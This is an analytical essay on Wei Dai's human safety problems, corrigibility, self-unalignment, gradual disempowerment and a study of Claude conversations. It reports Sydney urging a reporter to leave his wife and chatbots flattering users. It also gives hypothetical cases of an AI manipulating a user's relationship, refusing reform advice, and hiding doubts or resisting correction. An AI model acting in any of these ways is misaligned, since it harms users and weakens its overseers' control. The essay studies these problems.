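One researcher thought Dai was wrong to distinguish moral philosophers from people who compete for status, since philosophers also compete for status but in a group that rewards different behaviour. On this view, people's real values are largely genetic and hardly change, while the values they find it useful to claim vary. An AI could therefore disregard the claimed values and give each person a private utopia, as isolated from everyone else's as that person wished. The researcher thought that not all of these utopias would be admirable, but that nearly everyone would prefer this future to extinction.

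Dai asked how people whose lives revolve around competing with others could be happy in isolation, and what would stop them from creating simulated people to lord it over. The researcher would have forbidden copying existing people without their consent but allowed creating new low-status people, and conceded that this could be bad.

To settle conflicts between people's wishes, the researcher proposed a bargaining process aimed at an outcome that everyone would prefer to dying. An AI lawyer would represent each person, so that nobody would gain from negotiating skill. Dai saw that the lawyers would still have a reason to lie. If a lawyer claims that its client would rather die than accept an ordinary outcome, the client may get a better one. But if too many lawyers do this, no outcome will seem acceptable to everyone, and the bargaining will fail.

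They also measured success differently. Dai guessed that a world of private utopias would fall about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. If extinction scores 1 and the best future scores 10<sup>30</sup>, the midpoint is 10<sup>15</sup>, which is far better than extinction but only a quadrillionth as good as the best future. The researcher was not a utilitarian and didn't think such a comparison mattered much. Dai wasn't sure he was one either, but he wanted a future he would not regret if he later concluded that utilitarianism was right.

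Dai admitted in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that he was playing a status game too. He wrote that people on LessWrong gain status by pointing out where others have not been careful or sceptical enough, and gave his own criticism of philosophers as an example. He still thought the LessWrong community had found the right form of moral progress, but members of other groups presumably think the same of theirs.

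### Would people's values correct themselves?

Christiano expected a roughly corrigible AI to keep improving its understanding of its overseer. He compared this to a basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from any starting point. On this view, designers only have to make the AI roughly corrigible to begin with.

In April 2022, in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai asked whether the same is true of the overseer. An overseer may have picked up bad values from an ideology, may refuse to hear arguments against them, or may not know which new experiences are dangerous. An AI that comes to understand this person better may only get better at acting on the overseer's mistakes. Dai thought that anyone concluding that a corrigible AI is safe must also assume that people who start with distorted values will end up with the right ones. But if human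 values have a broad basin, other ways of aligning AI may benefit from it too, and Christiano's argument for preferring corrigibility becomes weaker.

For example, suppose a woman's values are 30 points away from those she would hold after ideal reflection. If each round of reflection removes a fifth of that distance but adds 2 points through new errors, the distance falls towards 10 points and stays there. If her mistakes instead make her avoid criticism, so that the distance grows by 5 per cent a round, it passes 100 points after 25 rounds. She might also correct small errors but defend large ones. The basin is broad if she can still correct herself when her values are far from the ideal ones.

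One reply was that the basin is probably broad if people are careful enough. An AI could try to work out values roughly as people do and keep checking its reasoning for mistakes. On this view, general principles of good thinking are easier to get right than particular values, and good ones tend to correct themselves. Dai asked how likely people were to be that careful, given his generous estimate that the equivalent of three full-time researchers were studying the relevant questions.

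Another commenter argued that mistaken values are an existential problem only if they become permanent. The commenter still preferred corrigibility, because an AI that tries to learn the right values may lock in its first guess. Dai thought a corrigible AI could lock in mistakes just as easily if its overseer wanted it to, whereas if an AI had learned its overseer's values explicitly, researchers might at least inspect them and see that they were unsafe.

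A later critic denied that corrigibility depends on the overseer's basin. The critic argued that when a corrigible AI builds a successor, the successor refers back to the overseers, as someone might photocopy the original document each time instead of the last copy, so the AI's own errors do not accumulate. This explains why corrigible AI is different, but the critic assumed that the overseers stay the same, and Dai was worried that they might change.

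#### What if there is no bottom to the bowl?

Another reader knew of no way to identify a person's true values except as the ones she would reliably reach through careful reflection. If she would reach different conclusions each time, she has no single set of true values to be wrong about. The reader suggested studying this at retreats for moral reflection, with surveys before and after to see whether people's starting views predicted their final ones. Such a study could show whether people's views diverge over a few days, but if they converged, group influence might be the cause.

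The process may also have several possible end points. One commenter worried that people might approve of every step on the way to a terrible society, and that its members would have no complaints. He suggested that an AI, when in doubt, should choose the path that keeps people able to survive as hunter-gatherers. This would rule out a population that only stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains, but not a cruel society whose members were healthy and resourceful.

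A later post, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, is more optimistic about AI that learns people's values. According to the post, designers build such systems to converge on human values, and a fully aligned AI would make the decisions people would agree with if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. This gives the AI a reason to correct itself. But the post leaves open whether real people would ever come to think that clearly, so it doesn't settle Dai's question.

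### Fear of other people's values

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in an essay whether the usual reasons for fearing an AI's values also apply to other people. According to a common argument, a powerful enough AI whose values differ even slightly from ours will create a future we find worthless, because small differences matter more the harder someone pursues a goal. People's values also differ slightly from one another's, so if the argument is sound, it may give someone reason to fear a neighbour who gains the same power, or even a wiser future version of that neighbour.

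Carlsmith was following the economist Robin Hanson, who had challenged writers on AI risk to apply their reasoning to humans. Similar brains and upbringings may lead people to similar conclusions, an advantage that an AI may not share. Carlsmith also pointed out that people have a long history of dealing with one another, which writers who think only about strange new machines can easily forget. He accepted that a common danger can be a good reason to put disputes aside. In his example from *Game of Thrones*, a queen stays home to protect her throne while everyone else goes to fight an invading army of the dead.

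This resembles Dai's worry, but Carlsmith was asking whether people can trust one another's values, while Dai doubts whether they can trust their own. Someone who is confident in his own reflection but afraid of other people's might share Carlsmith's worry without sharing Dai's.

Carlsmith later came closer to Dai's subject in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he treats alignment as a philosophical problem as well as a scientific one. Academic philosophers have reached similar doubts in a different way. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that it is far from obvious that designers should align AI with human preferences, and point out that some people are sociopaths or sadists. The similarity is not evidence that they took the idea from Dai.

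#### Weak philosophical competence

In a 2024 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant used Dai's term in yet another way, dividing philosophical competence into two kinds. An AI with strong competence can deal with any philosophical question, including what moral claims are about. Weak competence covers only hard questions with factual answers that nobody can yet test, such as whether an AI would do something that its users, once properly informed, would consider terrible.

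The participant expected advanced AI to acquire the weak kind because it is useful for many tasks. Developers could also test for it by giving the AI puzzles whose answers they already knew. An AI with this ability could help them build stronger AI that remained aligned with people's intentions. The participant did not think the ability would be enough for an AI ruling without human oversight.

The other participant worried that an AI might be brilliant at untestable questions in physics and still fail to foresee what people would regret. He thought weak competence was badly neglected, and that things could go wrong quickly if developers achieved intent alignment without it. He wrote that the important part of weak competence seemed closely related to Dai's human safety problems.

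Dai originally used the term for a weakness in people, but here it is connected to a skill that an AI needs. An AI that can foresee regret can warn a user who cannot. However, when two reasonable ways of informing her would lead to opposite verdicts, choosing between them seems to require the strong kind of competence.

### Dai's later doubts about the remedy

In November 2025 Dai argued that company leaders and policymakers will probably not release an AI while a problem they understand is unsolved, but may release one despite a problem that is obscure to them. Researchers who solve only the easily understood problems may therefore bring the release forward and leave less time for the obscure ones. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, from the same month, reviews his efforts to make such problems easier to understand and links to the post about the basin of attraction, among others.

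Dai had long hoped that aligned AI would be good enough at philosophy to make up for human weaknesses. More recently he has argued that alignment and philosophical competence may conflict. Philosophers have not settled what values are, so a competent AI ought to be uncertain about this too. It should give some weight to the possibility that humans are violating an objective morality, or that its own values matter and differ from theirs, so it cannot be sure that it ought to serve people.

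Dai thinks training an AI to serve people may therefore distort its philosophical reasoning. The AI might come to deny that objective morality exists because this belief fits best with obedience. It might claim to be uncertain but never apply that uncertainty to its own values, or it might learn to hide its doubts. Corrigibility has a similar problem, since a wise AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about something important.

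One reader thought Dai was imagining a single AI with a self and purposes of its own. Developers might instead use some systems for philosophical research, others for strategic advice to human institutions, and simple tools for carrying out instructions. Dai's argument is weaker when applied to a system that can investigate morality without acting on its conclusions. Dai had said he was assuming a design in which an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives. Even in such a design, an AI might serve people while unsure that it ought to, as a lawyer can defend a client while unsure that the client deserves to win.

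If Dai is right about this conflict, though, the remedy he proposed in 2018 may not work. Designers could not simply transfer decisions from unsafe people to a wise and obedient AI, because training for obedience might make the AI less wise. He was still unsure how much to change his mind about this.

### Counting the uptake

A May 2025 copy of the *Human-AI Safety* index on GreaterWrong gives each post's points, which come from readers' votes. A later copy on the Alignment Forum, a related site for alignment researchers, has separate, lower totals.

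| Post by Dai | Date | LessWrong points | LessWrong comments | Alignment Forum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* | December 2018 | 69 | 38 | 23 |
| *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* | December 2018 | 102 | 25 | 34 |
| *Morality is Scary* | December 2021 | 221 | 116 | 66 |
| *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* | April 2022 | 114 | 18 | 43 |

These counts are weak evidence of influence, because people may vote for a post that is well written or that started a good argument. The post about the basin has more points than either of the 2018 posts but fewer comments, and a bug kept it off LessWrong's front page until a moderator reposted it. *Morality is Scary* does not use the term "human safety problem", so its readers could have liked the argument without learning the term.

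Judging by the posts indexed under it, the name did not catch on. The Alignment Forum's page for it was still a stub, with seven posts, four of them by Dai. GreaterWrong lists about two dozen, but most have little to do with his argument. These counts leave out work on related problems under other names, such as self-unalignment and gradual disempowerment.

Links from other writers are a little more informative. Several widely read posts link to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, including a 2023 review of alignment research with 348 points. A link shows that a writer knew about the argument, but not that he agreed with it or changed his work in response. Six years after Dai published a list of alignment problems that philosophers could work on, a few philosophers had told him that it was helpful or that they would consider working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete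 work that had followed.

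## 2023 to 2026: gradual disempowerment and its debt to the idea

People often want conflicting things, so an AI meant to serve someone has to decide which of her wishes to follow. Kulveit and rosehadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argued that most alignment proposals either ignore this decision or make it implicitly. Most of the ideas came from Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, and his co-author did most of the writing. In 2025 Kulveit and five colleagues argued at greater length that people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. Both works resemble Dai's writing on human safety problems, but there is little evidence that either came from it.

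### People who are not aligned with themselves

Kulveit described alignment as a relation between an AI and the person or group it serves. Every alignment proposal includes some definition, stated or not, of what it means for the AI to do what that person wants. He asked whether the person would meet the same standard by reliably doing what she wants, and he thought that by most existing definitions the answer is either no or unclear.

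In his simple model, a person has several parts with different goals, one picture of the world that all the parts share, and a procedure that turns the parts' goals into actions. "What she wants" could then mean the result of that procedure, the goals of the parts, or the result of a better procedure.

For example, imagine that a woman's ambition, affection and tiredness vote on how she will spend the next year.

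| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | New job | Family | Rest |
| Affection | Family | Rest | New job |
| Tiredness | Rest | New job | Family |

Two of the three parts prefer the job to family, two prefer family to rest, and two prefer rest to the job. If an AI asks her to choose between two of these options, and then between the winner and the third, the order of the questions decides the result, even though she answers each one honestly. She ends up with rest if the AI starts with the job and family, with the job if it starts with family and rest, and with family if it starts with the job and rest.

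Kulveit thought that existing proposals deal with such conflicts in one of three ways, usually without discussing them.

An AI can serve whatever her procedure produces. If she asks for help being more productive at work, the AI might notice that friends, sport and art take up much of her attention, and make her care less about them. A smart AI may understand that she doesn't really want this, but it is what she asked for.

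An AI can instead serve the parts directly and replace her procedure with a better one. In Kulveit's example, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner dialogue and concludes that he stays in the relationship only because he is afraid to live alone. It books somewhere horrible so the couple will quarrel and break up.

The remaining option is to learn everything about the person, including her internal conflicts, and then give the whole model of her more computing power. Some of her values may be much harder to compute than others, so the extra power may strengthen some at the expense of the rest. Kulveit thought the outcome might depend more on how the AI works than on what the person originally wanted.

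#### Can a better procedure settle the conflict?

Kulveit looked for a solution in existing theory but found only partial ones. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had proved a theorem about a machine that serves several players with different beliefs. If the machine never passes up a plan that every player expects to be better, it must give more and more weight to the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes.

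This can happen quickly. Suppose two players start with equal weight, and one gives each event that occurs a probability of 80 per cent while the other gives it 60 per cent. After ten events, the better predictor has (0.8/0.6)<sup>10</sup>, or about 18, times the other's weight, roughly 95 per cent of the total. Kulveit found this "somewhat cruel". If the players are parts of one person, a part whose goals take a lot of thought has less thought left for predicting the world, so it may lose influence regardless of how much its goals matter.

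He was less critical of Yudkowsky's CEV, which at least addresses the problem, but thought it was still far from anything an engineer could turn into a training method. Yudkowsky's measures in 2004 already included muddle, which is how far a person's wishes conflict.

One commenter, Charlie Steiner, was not troubled by the lack of a single answer. He reasoned that there are many stable outcomes because there are many ways to describe a person as having preferences, and he thought plenty of those outcomes were good. He expected any method with only one outcome to favour some wishes arbitrarily at some point. Kulveit replied that he was more worried about starting a process that nobody understands. He thought people had some idea of what to expect from humans who deliberate in isolation for thousands of years, but he did not trust a series of language models to deliberate for as long and decide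 how to train their own successors.

#### The chatbot and the reporter

Kulveit's real example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a *New York Times* reporter it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people took this as a clear case of misalignment. The reporter presumably did want to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, and Sydney gave him one. Microsoft seems to have told the chatbot to avoid offence, help the user and be engaging, and the declaration of love met the last of these instructions. Some people at Microsoft may have enjoyed the publicity while others worried about it.

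Kulveit meant that designers who have no explicit rule for a divided person or company can describe almost any behaviour as aligned with some part of it. He was not claiming that the chatbot was well aligned.

Dai's 2018 posts mostly concern people in unfamiliar situations, but Kulveit's holidaymaker is in a very familiar one, and his judgement may be as good as usual. He has no single set of wishes for an AI to serve, which is closer to Dai's earlier remark that most people don't know what their values are.

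### How institutions could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues moved from conflicts within a person to the institutions around her, asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of their answer is voting and consumer choice. These systems have also always needed human work and thought, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy and cooperative. If AI can do the work and the thinking, that reason disappears, and votes and purchases may also lose much of their force.

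Gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI disobeying anyone. A company might replace its accountants because software is cheaper, or a ministry might automate an office to clear a backlog, and each decision would make sense to the people making it.

| System | Why it needs people now | What AI could change | How this could affect the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers and customers | AI does the work, so people earn and spend a smaller share of income | Companies that profit from automation can pay to influence laws and opinion |
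| Culture | People create ideas, choose among them and pass them on | AI creates and selects more of what people see, and keeps them company | New attitudes can make it easier to hand over jobs and public offices |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers | Governments tax AI companies and automate their own work | Laws can favour the companies that supply the money |

People could lose influence without becoming poorer. In a hypothetical economy, total income is 100 units, of which wages make up 60. Automation then raises total income to 1,000 units, while wages stay at 60. Workers can buy as much as before, but their share of income has fallen from 60 per cent to 6, so companies have far less reason to care what workers want.

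Some critics think people could keep their share by owning part of every company through index funds, or by having governments tax AI and distribute the money. Defenders of the paper reply that an index fund may miss many of the companies that matter in a rapidly changing economy. They also think people in stable countries may be too confident that their property rights will last.

The political part of the argument draws on rentier states, countries whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Such a government can ignore its citizens more easily than one that would go bankrupt if they stopped working. A government funded by a few AI companies might be in the same position.

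Officials also limit what a state can do. A ruler who orders something monstrous needs people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors said that bureaucracies can so far only take actions that people can think of and are willing to perform. Automating this work could remove both limits.

A commenter objected that people have long been losing influence to bureaucracies and corporations, so AI would only continue an old trend. The reply was that even very unresponsive organisations have had to keep some people well and happy enough to run them, and AI would end that need.

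Kulveit and colleagues thought these changes would be hard to resist because each system affects the others. A country might pass laws to protect human jobs and encourage people to value human work. But companies could still profit from replacing workers and spend some of that profit on changing both the laws and the attitudes. The paper argues that people could eventually lose so much influence that they would have no practical way to regain it.

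### When AI shapes what people want

The paper's discussion of culture comes closest to Dai's subject, because culture affects what people want as well as what they can get.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Songs, customs and beliefs compete for attention, and until now they have spread only if people liked them enough to pass them on. This has given people some protection, because a belief that made all its followers too ill to talk would soon stop spreading. Once AI systems write, recommend and discuss much of what people read, an idea can spread partly because it suits those systems.

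Even a small amount of help from AI can matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful fashion has 1,000 followers and, without AI, would lose 10 per cent of them a month as people grew tired of it. After two years, about 80 would be left. If AI recommendations turned the monthly loss into a 10 per cent gain, there would be about 9,850, even though nobody intended the fashion to spread.

A change in what people want can also weaken the other controls without removing them. Citizens still vote and customers still choose, but their choices reflect wishes that AI helped to form. This may be value corruption. In most of the cases Dai described, an AI gives people something they asked for or seem to want, but in the paper the change can also come from competition among ideas across a whole society, without any AI trying to please a particular person.

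One critic accepted that AI could produce more appealing entertainment and companions, but didn't see how it would leave everyone badly mistaken about the state of the world. In his deliberately absurd example, people are starving while the country builds gold statues of AI gods. He asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing this out. He also asked why, if the media had already persuaded a tenth of the population to prefer the statues, everyone else wouldn't notice and protect themselves.

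His questions are hard to answer for such an obvious collapse, but easier for slower changes in what people consider normal, because those who would complain may have changed too. A defender of the paper said that ideologies in favour of handing power to AI were already appearing, and expected competition to help the groups that adopted them. There is little evidence for that prediction so far. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months, but people are exposed to their culture every day.

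### Did the argument come from Dai?

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists no work by Dai in its references and does not use the term "human safety problem". The text of *The self-unalignment problem* doesn't name him either, and he did not comment under it. Judged by citation, then, neither work shows any influence from Dai.

Both do refer to Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites it to support the view that humans are unlikely to lose power suddenly. A commenter thought this misrepresented the essay, which includes a scenario in which humans do lose power suddenly and mostly argues against the idea that AI abilities will take everyone by surprise. The 2023 post refers to the essay when warning that markets may pressure people to simplify complicated values. Both are clearly indebted to Christiano's work on how AI might fail, rather than to his exchanges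 with Dai about value corruption.

The post also names Critch and Yudkowsky. Kulveit blamed Yudkowsky for a tradition of trying to solve alignment while ignoring almost everything about the people the AI is supposed to serve. Dai had similarly criticized the assumption that the person an AI learns from already has the answer.

In a 2025 discussion, Kulveit gave a partial account of where his idea came from. He recalled talking to Christiano about the subject many years earlier and thinking that self-unalignment was one of their real disagreements. Kulveit believed that putting a bundle of conflicting values through a process like iterated amplification could lead almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He still held this view, although he admitted that current AI systems seemed to extrapolate values surprisingly sensibly.

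Dai may have influenced Kulveit indirectly through Christiano, who argued with Dai at length and credited him with inspiring part of a 2021 essay. But in his account, Kulveit doesn't say that Christiano passed on any of Dai's arguments, or even that he and Christiano had their conversation after Dai's posts. Conflicting desires are also an old subject, and two people could easily have applied it to AI separately. On the available evidence, Kulveit's work resembles Dai's but does not derive from it.

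The newer argument reached an audience that Dai's posts had not. In 2018 Shah said that papers on human safety problems felt harder to publish. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published a version of the disempowerment paper as a position paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

### Bad judgement and lost influence

The two arguments also describe different failures, and either can happen without the other.

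Human safety problems can occur without disempowerment. A hypothetical example is a small island whose inhabitants own all their machines equally. The machines act only on the islanders' votes and always carry out the result. The islanders ask for help with grief, and an AI designs an implant that removes it. Everyone tries a demonstration and is delighted, and they vote unanimously to adopt it. On calmer reflection, they would have been horrified to stop missing their dead. They have kept all their influence but used it to damage something they cared about.

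Disempowerment could happen without a human safety problem, because people with sound judgement could still lose their influence. In a hypothetical country, the citizens are unusually wise. They know what they want, they agree about it, and no persuasive argument has fooled them. But AI runs the factories and public offices, and the government depends on taxes from a dozen AI companies. When the government sells the last public forest to one of those companies, the citizens object. They go on strike, which has no effect because nobody needs their work. They also stop buying the company's products, but they were never important customers. Finally, they vote for another party, which gives in to the companies because it depends on them for revenue too.

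The remedies can therefore conflict, because wise citizens need more power, while the islanders might be better off with a little less, or at least with a rule that made them wait. Transferring power to safer AI systems, as Dai suggested in 2018, would protect the islanders from themselves. But if a whole civilisation did it, *Gradual Disempowerment* would count this as the loss of influence it warns against.

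The two failures may make each other worse. People who judge badly may give up influence they would want to keep, and people without influence can't correct an institution that is corrupting their values.

### Would aligned advisers warn people in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the main objection in the discussion of the paper. He doubted that people would gradually lose all their power if developers could get one AI to serve the intentions of one person, which he called single-single alignment, and if doing so added little to the cost of the AI.

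In that world, people could ask their AI systems what would happen under a proposed law or company structure. If the answer was that humans would end up powerless, they would choose something else. Greenblatt didn't think this required everyone to cooperate. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, so each has a selfish reason to ask and to act on the answer. He could imagine a few people seizing power from everybody else, but he found it much harder to believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before the organisations they ran had deluded them.

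One of the paper's authors called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed. Another participant on the paper's side agreed that alignment with designers' intentions might be enough, but thought this depended on how hard it was to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination was easy, but otherwise they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Everyone's adviser could warn them about a race to give AI more authority, and they could still join it because they expected their rivals to.

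#### Advisers that work for institutions

Another reply from the paper's side was that AI advisers would probably serve the companies and governments that develop and run most AI, and that these institutions are less aligned with people than they seem. Even a chief executive or a prime minister often serves an institution more than they direct it. They receive money and status in return, and may sincerely believe they are making their own choices.

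The same participant imagined asking a wise, well-behaved AI for help in such a world. The AI politely confirms that society is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. It then says it can't advise anyone on how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers would object, and offers some mental health advice instead. In 2018, Dai had made a similar point about company assistants.

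This reply is effective against the assumption that everyone will have an independent adviser, but less so against Greenblatt's argument about the most powerful people, who could probably get one.

#### Advice that people don't want

A commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI whose job is to satisfy their preferences will not create any. Someone may prefer not to question a cherished belief or think about a distant problem, and an AI that respects this preference is still doing what the person wants. When a choice has both a good and a bad result, the AI can also change what the person prefers by drawing attention to one of them.

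The commenter thought developers could avoid this by building an AI that gives more weight to the preferences people would endorse on reflection. But the wisdom would then come from the developers, most of whom may not be especially wise either, and the AI would be changing its users on purpose. He was unsure whether people would still be in control of such a system.

Someone else suggested that people who ignore good advice would lose influence to people who listen. On this view, it would be a single loss, and the listeners could still look after humanity's interests. The commenter answered that some problems need nearly everybody to act sensibly. If half of the relevant leaders let their AI systems negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

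Shah's optimism in 2018 depended on people wanting to be careful. Greenblatt's argument requires only that people want to keep their own power, which is much more common than wanting to correct one's values. His argument therefore answers worries about disempowerment better than it would answer Dai's worries about value corruption.

Greenblatt seems to have seen this distinction. He agreed that people might use the resources of space badly because they had not thought carefully, or "go crazy" under extremely persuasive AI and other cultural forces. He also thought a drift in values was more plausible than the paper's scenario. So someone can reject most of the case for gradual disempowerment and still share much of Dai's worry.

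#### The price of staying in charge

Another defender of the paper thought asking for advice would be too slow. If AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for its human leaders to think may not survive. He described two competing groups. One lets its AI do whatever makes the group most powerful, while the other requires certainty that its human members will stay in charge. He expected the first group to win and its humans to lose control.

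Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive, and whether the cautious group would keep falling behind or would lose resources only once. If two groups start with equal resources and caution makes one of them lose a fifth of its resources once, that group will hold 44 per cent of the combined total for as long as both grow at the same rate. If caution instead slows its growth to 15 per cent a year while the other group grows at 20 per cent, its share will fall to about 11 per cent after 50 years.

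The defender expected safety to remain a competitive disadvantage, because people would keep finding chances to give up some of it for better performance. Trusting even a perfectly aligned AI without expensive checks would be irresponsible, and rivals could skip the checks. Nobody has measured this disadvantage, and it may well shrink as people get better at checking AI systems.

They also discussed whether people would survive at all. Greenblatt argued that feeding everyone costs only about 1 per cent of world output today, and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. Another participant pointed out that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would cost roughly all of today's output. That too could become a small share of a much larger economy, but whoever controlled the economy would have to choose to spend it.

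Greenblatt's objection is a good reason to doubt that every human would lose power, but a weaker reason to expect most people to keep any. In the discussion, he thought it plausible that many people would lose their jobs and that a small number would control much of the economy. He said the typical person should not find his argument reassuring.

### Other objections

The critic who asked about the gold statues also thought power would probably concentrate among humans rather than pass to AI. He wanted a simple story, with each step plausible, in which even shareholders and dictators end up powerless. One of the paper's authors agreed that the paper needed more on how its argument relates to an AI takeover. The author was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a takeover more likely, and expected legal rights for AI to be one of the most important steps.

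A later critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, puts the risk at about a tenth of that from extreme concentration of power or from a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Another participant in the earlier discussion guessed 40 per cent for "something in the ballpark" of gradual disempowerment, but his figure included extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. The two estimates therefore do not directly contradict each other, and neither comes from a detailed calculation.

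*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also discusses whether people could respond to problems as they appeared. This should work for problems that are easy to see and reverse, such as an automated office that treats people unfairly. Kulveit and colleagues are most worried about changes that reduce people's ability to respond, so a problem could become obvious only after people had lost the means to fix it.

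The critique's other main question is whether handing decisions to AI would be bad at all. On this view, people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so if aligned AI would do better, keeping control from it could be a grave mistake. Dai's account of human weakness supports this objection as easily as his own concerns, though by 2025 he doubted that developers could train an AI to be both obedient and wise.

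Commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett suggested that a peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats, for example, lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people today regret it. But the people who gained influence at their expense were also human, and their interests clearly count. The comparison depends on whether AI systems have interests of their own, and on what happens to humans once they depend on the goodwill of others.

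*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues. It points out that these scenarios rest on the assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI technology will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. But a society that is losing jobs and influence might slow the technology down. Defenders would presumably answer that the companies and governments with the most to gain would resist a slowdown. Dai's argument depends less on uninterrupted progress, since an AI that already exists could find a persuasive but wrong argument.

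### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Most of the debate so far rests on imagined societies, but some of the smaller effects can already be measured. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic, for patterns that could disempower the user. They used a method designed to protect users' privacy and described their study as the first large-scale analysis of this kind. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this study and *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the link between the two is much clearer than any link to Dai.

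Severe potential for disempowerment appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 conversations in the sample. Rates were substantially higher when people discussed personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

Sharma and colleagues found worrying patterns in chatbot conversations. In some, the chatbot emphatically flattered users while agreeing that they were being persecuted or were extraordinarily important. In others, it gave definite moral verdicts on someone outside the conversation. It also wrote complete personal messages on matters where the user's values were at stake, and users appeared to send them word for word.

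The last two patterns are the most relevant to human safety problems. A woman who describes a quarrel with her brother gives the AI only her side. If the AI declares that he is in the wrong and writes the message that ends their relationship, she may act on a moral judgement that neither she nor the AI was in a position to make. The AI may only have been trying to help, as in Dai's cases of accidental corruption.

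But the headline figure measures the potential for disempowerment, not the share of users whose values changed. A user may ask for a script because she has thought the matter through but writes badly. To establish value corruption, researchers would need to know what she valued beforehand and whether she would reject the change after careful reflection. A friend might have taken her side just as quickly, so the rate alone can't show whether the chatbot made things worse. The figure also comes from one company's product, and other chatbots may behave better or worse.

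A low rate can still affect many people. At a rate of one in a thousand, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have up to 10,000 severe cases daily. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time. This could reflect changes in the AI, its users or what they talk about, and these explanations would call for different responses.

The result closest to Dai's concern is that users rated interactions with greater disempowerment potential more highly. Sharma and colleagues cautiously suggest that users' short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term power over their own lives. If so, asking users whether they are satisfied will not reveal the problem, and an AI that learns from their approval may make it worse.

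A small preference could have a large effect if training repeated it. If users approve of 80 per cent of severe conversations and 70 per cent of others, and each new version of an AI learns only from the conversations they approve of, the odds of a severe conversation rise by a factor of 8/7 with each version. A rate of one in a thousand would grow to nearly four in a thousand after ten versions. Developers can also train against these patterns, so the real rate need not rise like this, but to do so they need some standard of what is good for users other than their approval.
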